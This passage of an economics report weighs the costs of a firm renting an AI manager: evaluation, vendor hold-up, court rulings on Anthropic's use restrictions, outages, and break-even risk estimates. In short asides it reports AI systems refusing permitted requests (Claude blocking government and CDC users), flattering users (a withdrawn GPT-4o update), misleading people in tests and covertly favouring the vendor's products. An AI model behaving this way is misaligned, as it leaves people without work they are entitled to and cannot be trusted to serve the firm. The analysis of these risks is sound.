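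In a letter of 4 December 2026 to the chair of a House of Commons committee, Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland declined to provide the unredacted report and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). A firm that pays the vendor $1 million a year is unlikely to get access that a parliamentary committee was refused.

METR was studying the pace of research, and a board choosing a manager would have different questions, such as how often the system misled people in the vendor's private tests. The vendor would have similar reasons for secrecy, and bad answers could also lose it the sale. A firm would probably benefit most from copying METR's right to disclose whether its conclusions depended on redacted material. That clause puts little burden on the vendor, and with it the board would know when it is relying on the evaluator's word.

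METR took no money from Anthropic for the assessment, which protects METR's independence but means that someone else has to fund such work. If one customer paid for an evaluation and the evaluator published it, every other customer would benefit for free, so each has a reason to wait for another to pay.

### Whether these costs are new

Jensen and Meckling count the cost of setting operating rules as monitoring, so their definition already covers specification. A mandate for acquisitions is an operating rule whether the manager is a human or an AI, and a firm that lets a human executive buy companies also pays lawyers to write down his limits. This report lists specification separately because it may cost much more for an AI manager, but a firm that adds up its agency costs must then leave it out of monitoring to avoid counting it twice. The firm can count the cost of devising a rule as specification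 and the cost of enforcing it as monitoring.

Evaluation costs fit less neatly into Jensen and Meckling's 1976 scheme, which leaves them off its list of agency costs. In it, investors already predict a manager's behaviour correctly on average, so they have no reason to vet him. These costs are nevertheless old, since firms routinely interview executives, check their references and pay head-hunters, and economists have long studied the problem of hiring people who know more about themselves than the employer does.

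Test recognition and restricted access are also problems when hiring human managers. Every candidate knows when he is being interviewed, so boards ask his former colleagues how he behaved on ordinary days. Former employers often reveal less than they know, but unlike an AI vendor, they are not usually trying to make a sale.

The larger difference is how often the firm has to pay. Suppose a firm spends $1 million searching for a human chief executive, who stays for five years. Vetting then costs $200,000 a year. If an AI manager changes version three times a year, whether or not the firm wants the change, and each version needs the $320,000 of trials from the example, evaluation costs $960,000 a year. Firms could share some of this cost. If two-thirds of it goes to testing the underlying model and 100 firms split that part, each firm pays about $330,000 a year, mostly to test its own instructions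 and permissions. Firms can't share the work of interviewing a human candidate in the same way, because only one of them can hire him.

A comparison with a human manager should include only the increase in specification and evaluation costs. In these examples, the annual cost of evaluation rises by $130,000 if firms share the trials and by $760,000 if they don't. The firm that would have spent $2 million on a human executive's mandate for acquisitions spends $5 million on the AI manager's, so specification cost rises by $3 million. Replacing the executive also adds $3 million to residual loss.

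## Dependence on the AI vendor

A firm that rents its AI manager has little control over what the vendor charges, what it forbids or when it changes the system. The firm can choose another vendor before it has built anything around the system, but a year later switching may be expensive, and the vendor can take advantage of that.

### Hold-up

Economists call it hold-up when a firm makes an investment that is worth much more with its present supplier than with any other, and the supplier then demands better terms. Suppose a firm spends $5 million connecting an AI manager to its payment system, rewriting procedures and training reviewers to read the logs. If only $2 million of this work would be useful with another vendor's system, the firm would have to redo $3 million of it to switch. The vendor can therefore raise its charges by up to $3 million in total before the firm would gain by leaving.

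In *Redrawing the AI Map*, Hydari and Muzaffar (2026) apply this idea to AI agents, tracing it to Klein and colleagues (1978). They also describe "rule debt", which would make it harder to change vendors. Employees tell an AI agent in plain English when to escalate a claim or how to rank suppliers, and these instructions become company policy even though they have no owner, version history or test record. Someone eventually has to find them, test them and reconcile them with official policy. A firm that changed vendors would have to do this all at once, because the new system might interpret the same sentence differently. For 3,000 rules, at two hours each and $150 an hour, the work would cost $900,000.

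Fear of hold-up can be costly even if the vendor never raises its price. Suppose the firm could save $1 million by spending $600,000 to adapt its warehouses to the AI manager's way of ordering. The saving depends on keeping this vendor, so the firm expects to give up half of it through a higher price when the contract is renewed. Since it would then keep only $500,000 of the saving, the firm doesn't make the investment, and it and the vendor lose a combined gain of $400,000.

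### The vendor's share of the saving

Rhee's case for AI managers assumes that the vendor charges little enough for an AI manager to cost the firm less than a human one. Suppose a human manager costs a firm $50 million a year in management fees and agency costs, and an AI manager costs $20 million before the vendor's charge. The vendor can then charge up to $30 million. At that price, the firm pays $50 million either way and the vendor takes the whole gain.

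Even if the purchase price is not a true economic cost, as Rhee argues, a firm that pays exactly what the system is worth to it is no better off. Its shareholders gain only if the price is lower, and only competition among vendors is likely to keep it lower.

Suppose a rival vendor would supply an equally good system for 10. While the firm is still choosing, no vendor can charge it more than 10. Once the firm has installed a system, its vendor can charge up to 10 plus the cost of switching to the rival, spread over the years the firm would expect to use the rival's system.

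| Cost of moving, per year | Highest charge | Firm's total cost | Saving compared with a human manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| 5 | 15 | 35 | 15 |
| 15 | 25 | 45 | 5 |
| 20 | 30 | 50 | 0 |
| 30 | 40 | 60 | −10 |

The last row exceeds the limit of 30, which applies only while the firm can return to a human manager at no extra cost. If the firm has dismissed its executives, and replacing them and rebuilding their staff would cost another 10 a year, the vendor can charge 40. The firm then pays 60 for management that used to cost 50 and has no cheaper alternative.

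A board that expects the vendor to overcharge it later can ask for compensation in advance. If it expects to be overcharged by 15 a year for four years, it can ask for 60 off the price of installation, and vendors competing for a new customer might agree. The shareholders would then lose nothing on average, like the buyer of shares who foresaw the founder's perks. But few boards have ever switched AI managers, so they would have to guess the cost of switching.

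### Whether today's prices will last

A vendor that is losing money has a reason to raise its prices. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $16.96 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Even so, its prices do not look far below its costs. Prices just over 3 percent higher would have eliminated the loss if customers had bought as much. The loss also included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations, without which the company would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts, which costs much more than capacity it books years ahead.

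OpenAI runs large losses and may need to charge more. The losses don't prove that it sells its current models for less than they cost to run, because AI developers also spend heavily on building future models, but somebody eventually has to pay for those too.

For now, competition is pushing prices down. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts on new versions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is about 3.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue.

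Anthropic also depends on its customers. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that they can leave at any time, while the company has to pay for its computing regardless. Rijo puts its commitments at $895.4 billion over two decades. That averages about $45 billion a year, or two-thirds of what the company would earn in a year at its third-quarter rate. A vendor with fixed costs this large can't afford to frighten many customers away. But Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so it isn't desperate for money.

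A firm's AI bill can rise even while prices fall. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), a consultant describes a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent in September, meaning that the same customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier, presumably because they used the models far more. An AI manager that decides how long to work on a problem and how many other agents to use needs a limit on its own running costs as well as on its purchases.

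The price of a given level of ability will probably keep falling as long as several good vendors compete, but a board should still allow for a higher bill. In the example, doubling the charge from 10 to 20 would cut the saving from 20 to 10.

### Terms of use and the Anthropic rulings

Vendors also restrict what customers may do with their systems. In autumn 2025, for example, the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In early 2026 the government declared the company a supply-chain risk, and courts in Washington and California then reached opposite conclusions about whether the government could do so.

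In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit appeals court upheld the department's decision by two votes to one on 25 September. The court noted that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. A dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation had also left the department unsure that the system would work when needed.

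The statute defines a supply-chain risk partly as the risk that someone will "manipulate" a system. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, reports in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the majority took the word to require only skilful control, not a bad motive. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She objected that under the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk merely by being willing and able to enforce restrictions the department finds unreasonable.

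The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) had reached the opposite result on 27 August, in a case under a different statute. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism. Neither side disputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a model once it was running on the department's systems. To change anything, the company would have to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers would test before using. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, published by a policy institute, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a customer faces when an essential vendor reserves control over lawful uses.

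The appeals ruling may not last. Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing in October, and Morse thinks the court will probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

The two rulings are easier to reconcile on the technology than on the law, because a vendor may be unable to change a model after delivery even though what it trained into the model remains. An ordinary firm is more exposed to the vendor than the department was, because the commercial version of Claude also has safeguards that can intervene while it is working. In 2025 the commercial version refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access. A drug company's AI manager might face similar refusals.

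The dispute also gives some idea of how long it takes to leave a vendor. The Treasury removed Anthropic's models from its systems within a week, while the Department of War gave its units 180 days. The department probably used Claude in more complicated ways, and a firm with an AI manager would be in a similar position. Such a firm could also have to leave because of a quarrel between its vendor and the government. One of Anthropic's partners switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns.

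### Outages, retired versions and silent changes

OpenAI had an outage in June 2025 that disrupted ChatGPT for much of a day. When a human chief executive falls ill, the deputies carry on, but an outage could simultaneously stop an AI manager, the agents that work for it and the AI supervisor that checks them. A service that works 99.5 percent of the time is down for about 44 hours a year. At $50,000 an hour, that downtime would cost the firm about $2.2 million.

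Vendors also retire versions that customers want to keep. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025 and restored it for paying customers after complaints. When a vendor retires the version that a firm uses as a manager, the firm has to test the replacement.

An unannounced change may cost more than an announced one, because the firm doesn't know to test for it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model flatter its users. That September, Anthropic disclosed that infrastructure faults had made some of Claude's answers worse over the preceding weeks. If an AI manager makes 2,000 decisions a day and such a change raises the share of bad ones from 1 to 3 percent, it makes 40 more bad decisions a day. At $1,000 each, these cost the firm $560,000 in two weeks. Running the same few hundred test cases every morning would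 probably reveal the change much sooner.

### Shadow principals

A vendor can also influence decisions while everything appears to work normally. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents’ Shadow Principals*, calls the companies that develop AI agents "shadow principals" because they have persistent but partly hidden influence over agents that supposedly act for the user. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, extend the term to platforms and advertisers.

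Suppose an AI manager buys $5 million of computing a year and favours its own vendor's computing service, which costs 8 percent more than an equally good one. The shareholders lose $400,000 a year. The loss is the same whether the vendor intended the bias or it came from a lot of favourable material about the vendor in the training data. Unlike the director who adjusted the scoring weights to favour his freight company, the vendor leaves no trace in the firm's files. The board can look for the bias by giving the system the same bids with the suppliers' names swapped.

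Some of the vendor's influence is useful to shareholders. A system that refuses to pay a bribe may save them a large fine.

### Remedies and their costs

The firm can keep a second vendor's system ready. In the earlier example, suppose this costs 3 a year and reduces the cost of moving from 15 to 5. The first vendor can then charge 15 instead of 25, and the firm's total falls from 45 to 38, including the 3. The second system also helps during an outage. But to be ready, it needs its own tests, permissions and trained reviewers, and it may share some of the first system's weaknesses.

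An open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, gives the firm more control. Economists since Grossman and Hart (1986) have stressed that the owner of an asset decides the many things contracts leave open. A firm with its own copy can keep it unchanged for as long as it likes, and nobody can raise its price. But the firm has to pay for hardware and engineers, gives up the vendor's warranties, and may get a weaker manager. If running its own copy costs 16 a year and worse decisions add 6 to the original 20, its total cost is 42, which is more than if it kept a second vendor ready but less than if it paid the first vendor 25. The option has some value even to a firm that never uses it, because such a firm would refuse to pay any vendor more than 22 plus the cost of moving.

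Under software escrow, an older remedy, a third party keeps a copy of the product and releases it to the customer if the vendor goes bankrupt or ends the service. But a customer can't use a large model without the hardware to run it, and vendors will be reluctant to give a third party their most valuable asset. Escrow also doesn't protect against a price rise unless the contract makes that a reason for release. The Department of War got a working copy that Anthropic couldn't alter, which is better than escrow, but its agreement was worth up to $200 million.

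Most firms will have to rely on ordinary contract terms, such as a price cap, a year's notice before the vendor retires a version, and help with leaving the vendor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered the department help with leaving. Vendors will charge for these promises. A price cap is better than a fixed price, which can leave the firm overpaying when market prices fall. A firm with little bargaining power may not get terms that suit it. Rijo reports that Anthropic has more than 1,900 customers that each spend over $1 million a year.

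### Comparison with a star executive

A firm can be just as dependent on a person. If important customers would follow the chief executive to a competitor and cost the firm $15 million, he can ask for up to $15 million more to stay.

An executive who threatens to leave would also hurt himself by going. Much of what he knows about the firm would be useless elsewhere, and he may forfeit shares that he would have received by staying. An AI vendor with thousands of customers loses little when one of them leaves, so it can bargain harder. But its other customers will notice if it exploits one of them, and it can't retire or die as an executive can. A firm can also write a contract that obliges a vendor to keep supplying it or pay damages, whereas courts will not force an executive to keep working.

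If the human manager's 50 a year already includes what he extracts by threatening to leave, the firm saves that amount when it replaces him, and only what the vendor extracts beyond it is a new cost. Renting an AI manager also does not entirely end a firm's dependence on star executives, since the vendor may depend on its own. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic lists Amodei's reputation among its business risks.

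### Agency cost or cost of contracting

Jensen and Meckling's definition of agency costs covers losses from decisions that someone makes on the principal's behalf. A vendor that raises its price is bargaining with the firm, as a steel supplier might, rather than making a decision for it, so the increase falls outside the definition. This is true even if the vendor counts as the firm's agent because it sells management services. An executive who asks for a higher salary is also an agent, but his raise is part of the management fee, not an agency cost.

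When the vendor's influence changes what the AI manager decides, the resulting loss is an agency cost in the ordinary sense. It therefore has to be separated from other losses caused by dependence on the vendor.

| What happens | Where the cost belongs |
|---|---|
| Vendor raises its charge | Management fee |
| Firm avoids investments that would tie it to the vendor | Cost of contracting |
| Firm keeps a second system ready | Cost of contracting |
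| Outage stops the AI manager | Cost of contracting |
| Vendor retires a version and the firm tests a new one | Evaluation cost |
| System favours the vendor's products or refuses useful work | Residual loss |
| Unannounced change makes decisions worse | Residual loss |

The boundary is not always sharp. For example, a second system is partly a monitoring expenditure if the firm also uses it to check the first one's decisions. But the division affects what a board should do. Closer supervision of the AI manager can reveal that it favours the vendor's products, but it won't lower the vendor's price. To get a lower price, the firm needs an alternative to the vendor.

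## The costs added up for one firm

An AI manager has to cost a firm less than the human managers it would otherwise employ, but nobody knows exactly what human managers cost. Published estimates of the value they lose range from under 1 percent to 16 percent of a firm's value. For a firm that could be worth $10 billion, that is about $70 million to $1.6 billion.

### Estimates of what human managers lose

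The highest estimate comes from *Firm Value and Managerial Incentives* (Habib and Ljungqvist, 2005). The paper measures performance by Tobin's Q, a firm's market value divided by the cost of replacing its assets. The average American firm in the sample had a Q about 16 percent below its potential, which lowered its market value by $1,432 million.

To find a firm's potential they use stochastic frontier analysis, which compares each firm with the best similar firms, whereas an ordinary regression compares it with the average. The equation in Habib and Ljungqvist's draft of November 2000 amounts to

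Q = *Xβ* + *v* − *u*.

Here *Xβ* is the highest Q that a firm with characteristics *X*, such as investment and research spending, can be expected to reach. Random noise, *v*, can be positive or negative, but the shortfall, *u*, is never negative and is zero for a firm that does as well as it can. A firm with a potential Q of 1.5 and an actual Q of 1.26 is 16 percent short of its potential. In 1993 the telephone company WorldCom had a below-average Q but was at its potential, while ADC Telecommunications had an above-average Q but was more than 10 percent short.

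The 16 percent estimate varied between drafts. The November 2000 draft put the shortfall at 12 percent, or $751 million, for 1,307 firms between 1992 and 1997. Another early draft by Habib and Ljungqvist gave 10 percent for 1,487 firms over the same years. The shortfall also includes the effect of anything that holds a firm back but is missing from the equation. Habib and Ljungqvist list ability, along with effort and attitude to risk, among the reasons managers get different results. An AI manager would recover the whole 16 percent only if it were as good as the managers of the best firms.

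Westermann's *Measuring Agency Costs over the Business Cycle* (2018) gets a much lower figure because it counts much less. In her model, the manager takes part of the firm's net income for himself. Interest payments leave him less to take, so he borrows less than the shareholders would like, and the firm misses tax deductions. He may also overinvest. She uses data on firms' finances and executive pay to infer how much each manager takes, then compares the firm's value with what it would be if he took nothing.

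On average, managers take 0.43 percent of net income, and firms as a whole lose 0.72 percent of their value. Most firms in the half where managers take less lose almost nothing. In the other half, the loss is 1.7 percent, the figure given in the paper's abstract. The overall loss falls from 0.87 percent in booms to 0.48 percent in recessions, because a firm that has borrowed little is less likely to default. An AI manager that borrowed as much as shareholders wanted would save the firm money in booms and lose some of those savings in recessions.

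Morellec, Nikolov and Schürhoff (2014), in *Agency Conflicts Around the World*, also infer agency costs from how much firms borrow, using firms in 14 countries. In the final version, from 2018, Morellec and colleagues put the average loss at 5.4 percent of firm value. Only 43 percent of that, or 2.3 percent of firm value, is lost altogether, and the rest moves from one group of investors to another. They study conflicts between controlling and minority shareholders and between shareholders and lenders. A family that controls a firm would also control its AI manager, so replacing a human manager with an AI would probably recover little of this loss.

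The estimates differ so much mainly because they measure different things. A timid executive who turned down good projects but never took company money for himself would raise Habib and Ljungqvist's 16 percent but not Westermann's 1.7 percent. Her figure is therefore too low for the whole residual loss, while theirs is probably too high because it includes some shortfalls that no owner could have avoided.

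### Heaton's objection

Heaton (2019), in *Corporate Governance and the Cult of Agency*, thinks economists should give up agency theory. He quotes Stephen Ross, one of its founders, complaining that "no phenomenon seems beyond the reach of 'agency costs'". Economists call it empire building when managers buy other companies and enjoying the quiet life when they don't. They attribute a firm's good results to monitoring and its bad results to residual loss. Heaton also finds direct measurements unconvincing, partly because they have to use small businesses for comparison.

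Heaton believes that most managers are loyal. Company law already punishes self-dealing, and competition leaves little room for slack. Jensen and Meckling answered that a firm can survive competition despite its agency costs if its competitors' agency costs are at least as large. Heaton calls this circular. But it suggests a test, because if AI managers lowered agency costs, firms that kept human managers would start losing business to firms run by AI.

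Heaton blames managers' failure to maximise value on optimism or on the law, which lets directors put a company's long-term survival ahead of its current share price. Optimism has an advantage as an explanation because surveys can measure it. Optimistic managers overpay for acquisitions, and a study Heaton cites found that three-quarters of financial misstatements reflected an optimistic bias that was not necessarily intentional.

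The objection applies with some force to the 16 percent gap, which could have come from almost anything because Habib and Ljungqvist measure it without observing its causes. But they also report that firms came closer to their potential when the chief executive owned more shares, as the theory predicts, and this result could have gone the other way.

The loss also remains if the cause was optimism, since a realistic owner would not have overpaid. But the cause affects how much an AI manager can save. An AI without greed that is just as optimistic about acquisitions will overpay just as much. And if the board has openly chosen survival over share price, an AI manager under the same board will follow that policy too.

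A firm can avoid this elasticity in its own comparison by deciding in advance what it will count, such as any acquisition it writes down by more than half within five years.

### Pay, directors, audits and insurance

The costs that firms pay directly are much easier to find. According to Associated Press' *How AP and Equilar calculated CEO pay* (2026), the median chief executive in its survey of large American companies in the S&P 500 index received $17.7 million in 2025. The median salary was only $1.3 million, and the median stock award was $10.9 million.

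Median perks were $310,369, far less than any of the estimates of residual loss. Perks rose by 17.7 percent in a year. Batish (2026), in *2026 Equilar*, connects the rise to spending on security after the murder of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, and few shareholders would call such spending self-indulgent.

Smaller companies pay less. The median in the much broader Russell 3000 was $6.7 million for 2024, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *CEO and Executive Compensation Practices in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500*.

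Spencer Stuart's *2025 S&P 500 Director Compensation* (2025) puts average director pay at $336,352. *Board Composition* (2026) counts 5,204 independent directors in the index, or about ten per company, so a typical board costs around $3.5 million a year. FERF's *Audit Fees Hold Firm, Relationships Are Evolving* reports a median audit fee of $7.96 million for 2024.

Directors' and officers' insurance, which pays when directors or officers are sued over how they ran the company, is cheap by comparison. The Baldwin Group's *2026 Directors & Officers Benchmarking Report* (2026) found median cover of $35 million among more than 250 public companies. At IBISWorld's benchmark price of $5,890 a year for each $1 million, that cover would cost about $206,000 a year. The price is a rough average across many kinds of buyer, but even at five times that price, the premium would be only about $1 million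 a year.

The New York Times Company is closer in size to a $10 billion firm than most S&P 500 companies are. Boardroom Alpha's *New York Times Co — Additional Proxy Materials (DEFA14A)* (2026) puts its market value at $12.2 billion. The company's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) shows a $2.76 million audit fee for 2025 and pay of $70,000 in cash and $185,000 in stock for each outside director, before committee fees.

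### One firm with human managers or an AI manager

Suppose a firm would be worth $10 billion if its managers always made the best decisions for shareholders. It pays its chief executive $13 million a year and four other senior executives $6.5 million each, for a total of $39 million. An AI manager could take over the decisions of all five, under the same human board.

Part of the $39 million only compensates the executives for the risk of being paid in shares. If the split is the same as in the earlier example, where $5 million in cash became a $6.5 million package, the management fee is $30 million and the extra pay for risk is $9 million. Habib and Ljungqvist found in their draft that boards had granted more options than were worth their cost, so some of the $9 million may be wasted.

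The first three columns of the table show annual costs, excluding residual loss, and the last column gives the assumption behind each line. The figures for the human managers are based on real bills where there are any, while those for the AI manager are guesses, several of them taken from earlier examples.

| $ millions a year | Human managers | AI manager | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management fee | 30 | 10 | Pay without the extra for risk; vendor's charge, including computing |
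| Monitoring: extra pay for risk | 9 | 0 | 3/13 of total pay; the AI system needs none |
| Monitoring: directors | 3 | 4 | Ten directors at $300,000; a third more work with an AI manager |
| Monitoring: audit | 4 | 4 | FERF's rate for large companies, on revenue of $7 billion |
| Monitoring: review of decisions | 0 | 6 | 21 extra reviewers at $200,000, plus logs and AI supervisors |
| Bonding | 1 | 2 | Executives' promises to hold shares and repay bonuses; vendor's safeguards and warranty |
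| Liability insurance | 0.2 | 1.2 | $35 million of cover; $1 million more for AI risks |
| Specification | 2 | 5 | The two acquisition mandates |
| Evaluation | 1 | 3 | Five searches at $1 million each every five years; three new versions a year at $1 million each |
| Vendor dependence | 0 | 5 | 3 for a second vendor's system, 2 for outages |
| **Total before residual loss** | **50.2** | **40.2** | |

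Liability insurance has its own line because the firm can look up the bill. The vendor's charge excludes the vendor's spending on safeguards, which is listed under bonding costs.

The AI manager saves the firm $10 million a year on these lines, entirely because the management fee falls by $20 million. Vendor dependence adds $5 million in costs, and everything else, from monitoring to evaluation, rises from $20.2 million to $25.2 million. A board that looked only at the total could easily miss that it was spending more on keeping the manager in line.

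The saving is also fragile. A vendor with little competition could take all of it by doubling its charge to 20. If the reviewers cost twice as much, the saving would fall from 10 to 4.

The number of executives the system replaces matters even more. If it replaced only the chief executive and its other costs stayed the same, the firm would still pay the other four executives $26 million a year and spend about $0.8 million a year searching for their successors. The AI manager would cost about $17 million a year more than the human one, before any residual loss. Some of its costs would fall with the smaller job, but testing the system and keeping a second vendor ready would cost nearly as much for one post as for five.

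### How large a risk the firm can accept

The firm has to convert residual loss from a loss of value into a yearly cost to put it in the same table. A loss of 1.7 percent of $10 billion is $170 million. If shareholders could earn 8 percent elsewhere, going without that $170 million costs them $13.6 million a year. A loss of 16 percent is $1.6 billion, which costs them $128 million a year at the same rate. With residual loss included, the human managers cost between $63.8 million and $178.2 million a year.

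Suppose the AI manager's only residual loss is a small chance each year, *p*, of losing the firm $1 billion, perhaps through a disastrous acquisition or a fault that affects all its agents at once. The AI manager then costs $(40.2 + 1,000*p*) million. On the low estimate, in which human managers lose 1.7 percent of the firm's value, the AI manager breaks even with them if *p* is 2.4 percent, or about one disaster in 42 years. On the high estimate, in which they lose 16 percent, it breaks even if *p* is 13.8 percent, or about one in 7 years.

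In general, the break-even chance is

*p* = (*H* + *S* − *R*) / *L*,

where *H* is the human managers' residual loss per year, *S* is what the AI manager saves on the other lines, *R* is the AI manager's ordinary residual loss and *L* is the size of the disaster. The next table varies *R* and *S*. Its third column repeats the case above. The fourth adds ordinary losses of $20 million a year, from gaps in the mandate, bad information and cheating. In the last column, the AI manager replaces only the chief executive, and *H* stays the same, which flatters the AI manager because four human executives keep their jobs.

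| Value lost under human managers | Cost per year, $ millions | Break-even chance | With ordinary AI losses of 20 | Replacing only the chief executive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72% | 5.8 | 1.6% | None | None |
| 1.7% | 13.6 | 2.4% | 0.4% | None |
| 5.4% | 43.2 | 5.3% | 3.3% | 2.6% |
| 16% | 128.0 | 13.8% | 11.8% | 11.1% |

"None" means the AI manager costs more even with no chance of a disaster. The 5.4 percent row is included as a middle value, since Morellec and colleagues measured other conflicts.

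Each $1 million change in any of the costs moves the break-even chance of disaster by 0.1 percentage points, so halving the vendor's charge would raise it by only half a point. Even if all the AI manager's costs before residual loss fell to zero, the firm that loses 1.7 percent under human managers could accept only a 6.4 percent chance of disaster. Using the high estimate of human losses instead of the low one raises the break-even chance by 11.4 points. Finding out how much value its present managers lose would therefore help the firm decide whether to appoint an AI manager more than negotiating any of the bills would.

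If the rate of return is 5 percent instead of 8, the same losses of value cost $8.5 million and $80 million a year, and the break-even chances fall to 1.9 and 9.0 percent.

Human managers can also lose $1 billion. The 16 percent probably includes some of those losses, because honest mistakes also keep a firm below its potential, but Westermann's 1.7 percent covers only losses from managers serving their own interests. If human managers had a 1 percent chance each year of making a $1 billion mistake, their expected annual cost would rise by $10 million, and the lower break-even chance would rise from 2.4 to 3.4 percent.

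A board would have trouble telling whether its AI manager's yearly chance of causing a disaster was low enough. To be 95 percent confident that the chance is below 2.4 percent, it would need about 126 years without a disaster. To be as confident that it is below 13.8 percent, it would need 21 years. A group of 126 firms could supply the evidence for the 2.4 percent figure in a single year, but only if they didn't share a model whose faults could affect them all at once.

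So a board should ask for much stronger evidence before replacing human managers it thinks are nearly as good as they could be. If its executives waste a sixth of the firm's potential, it can reasonably take a chance on an AI system it knows less about.

The board can do most about the size of the disaster. If limits on the system's permissions kept any loss below $200 million, the firm that loses 1.7 percent under human managers would break even at a disaster chance of 11.8 percent instead of 2.4 percent. The limits would have to apply to the system's total commitments, and the firm would miss some large opportunities. If those were worth $10 million a year, the break-even chance would fall to 6.8 percent, still nearly three times what it was without the limits. Insurance would help much less, since the largest AI policies on sale pay at most $50 million.

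### When cheaper delegation costs more

All these figures depend on the AI manager making the same decisions as the people it replaces. A firm that can delegate more cheaply will probably delegate more, and its total agency costs may then rise even though each decision costs less.

Suppose a firm's human managers make 1,000 decisions a year with agency costs of $20,000 each, or $20 million in total. An AI manager cuts the cost per decision by 80 percent, to $4,000, and the firm now delegates 10,000 decisions a year. Its agency costs double to $40 million. With an 80 percent cut, the total rises whenever the number of decisions grows more than fivefold. A retailer could exceed that by setting prices for each shop every week instead of for each region every quarter.

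The firm may still be much better off. It saves $16 million on the original 1,000 decisions. Nobody made the other 9,000 individually before, and the old regional price stayed in place. These new decisions add $36 million of agency costs, but if each improves on the regional price by $7,000, they bring in $63 million, for a net gain of $27 million. The firm gains $43 million altogether, even though its agency costs have risen by $20 million. The founder in Jensen and Meckling's paper made the same kind of choice when he accepted agency costs because he had a better use for the cash from selling his shares.

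If the new decisions are worth only $2,000 each, however, they lose the firm $18 million, which is more than it saved on the old ones. If they are worth about $2,200 on average, the firm breaks even. The firm does best by delegating decisions only until the next one would be worth less than $4,000.

A firm can easily overshoot that stopping point, because the bill for computing arrives every month and the residual loss may take years to appear. Suppose $1,000 of the $4,000 is spending the firm can see, and the other $3,000 comes from bad decisions it hasn't yet discovered. It will keep delegating decisions that each gain it $1,500 before agency costs, and lose $2,500 on each after them.

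The $4,000 may not stay constant either. If the firm can't hire reviewers as fast as it adds decisions, it will check a smaller share of them. A rare fault also has more chances to occur. If a system has a 0.3 percent chance per year of a $1 billion mistake when it makes 1,000 decisions, it would have a chance of about 3 percent when it makes 10,000 equally dangerous ones. That is above the 2.4 percent at which it broke even with the human managers. The firm can avoid most of this increase if the decisions it adds are mainly small and reversible, like weekly shop prices, which are much less dangerous than acquisitions.
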